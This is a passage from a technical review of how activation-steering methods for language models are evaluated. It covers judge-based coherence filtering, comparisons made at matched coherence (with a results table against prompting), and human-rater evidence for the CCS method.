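Rejecting replies that fail a check filters what users see without changing the steering vector. The bad replies that remain are the ones the check missed, so running it again on the accepted replies gives a perfect score no matter how many of them are bad.

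A separate test should fail in different ways from the check already used. If that check was a repetition filter, people could read the output. If a judge chose the setting, the steered model could be tested on a task with known answers. A second judge with the same instructions provides weaker evidence because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

In its tests on personality traits, *Steer Like the LLM* uses the same GPT-4.1-mini judge to remove incoherent replies from the training data, guide the search for a steering strength and produce the final coherence score.

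*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports separate evidence from 23 people who rated 296 replies without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings put the five methods in the same order as the judge's. Agreement on individual replies was much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for concept and 0.19 for fluency. The raters also found the CCS reply less fluent than the unsteered one on 33 per cent of instructions and less relevant on 41 per cent, a drawback that the paper plays down.

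Hundia and colleagues tried to replace such tests with a reading of the model's activations. They ran each steered reply through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint its projection fell on. On multiple-choice questions, this identified three of the five behaviours almost perfectly and the other two hardly better than chance. On open-ended replies, the results were inconsistent across behaviours and models.

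### Comparing methods at equal quality

A method can appear more effective just because its authors steered more strongly and accepted less coherent text. *Steer Like the LLM* therefore adjusts each method's strength until coherence reaches a chosen level, then compares how strongly the replies show the trait. It searches for two strengths with coherence just above and just below that level, and interpolates between their trait scores. If one strength gives coherence 84 and trait score 70, and the next gives 76 and 90, the interpolated trait score at coherence 80 is 80. Nobody has run the interpolated setting, so this score may be wrong if coherence collapses suddenly between the two strengths.

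The paper makes this comparison at a coherence of 80 out of 100 and at the level that prompting achieves, which allows a direct comparison with prompting. The scores below are averages over three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), each tested with 20 questions. The trained methods learn to reproduce how a prompt changes the model's activations, and two of them set a different strength for each token.

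| Method, at prompting's coherence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, fixed strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, prompting clearly beats both one-layer methods. The difference-of-means vector on Qwen looked much better at a coherence of 80, where it scored 74.8, so the coherence level at which a study matches its methods can change the conclusion. According to the paper, the trained one-layer method also beats prompting on two models at a coherence of 80. But prompting's scores come from a higher coherence, so that comparison gives steering an advantage that matching was meant to remove.

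When the trained methods steer every layer, the version whose strength varies by token beats prompting on all three models. The fixed-strength version beats prompting on two but does worse than prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gain over the one-layer methods seems to come from steering every layer, since the two versions differ by at most about 5 points. Both also depend on prompting, because they are trained on prompted replies that showed the trait and passed the coherence filter.

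The same study tested whether models follow formatting instructions, this time without matching coherence. Adding the trained one-layer method to a prompt raised accuracy on all four models, for example from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent on Mistral 7B and from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent on Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 on Mistral and barely changed on Gemma.

In other comparisons with prompting, the better method depended on the task. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, prompting beat CCS on AxBench, by 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama and 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma, while CCS did better on emotions, personality traits and truthfulness. The prompt was a single short instruction, whereas the researchers tuned CCS separately for each concept, so a better prompt might have narrowed CCS's lead on those tasks. In the 20-turn conversations, the share of replies that were both fluent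 and on the concept fell from 91 to 71 per cent with prompting and from 93 to 80 per cent with CCS. Each method had only 30 conversations, so the final gap between 71 and 80 per cent could be chance. The prompted replies stayed fluent but gradually lost the concept, while the CCS replies kept the concept but lost some fluency.

In an informal forum comment, wassname reports that the best steering method beat prompting in both directions on one persona, but gives no figures.

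Matching methods on coherence makes them equal on something a user would notice, provided the judge's scores are sound. Researchers could also match methods on divergence, which needs no judge, but divergence also counts the change that steering is meant to make, so two methods with equal divergence may produce text of very different quality.
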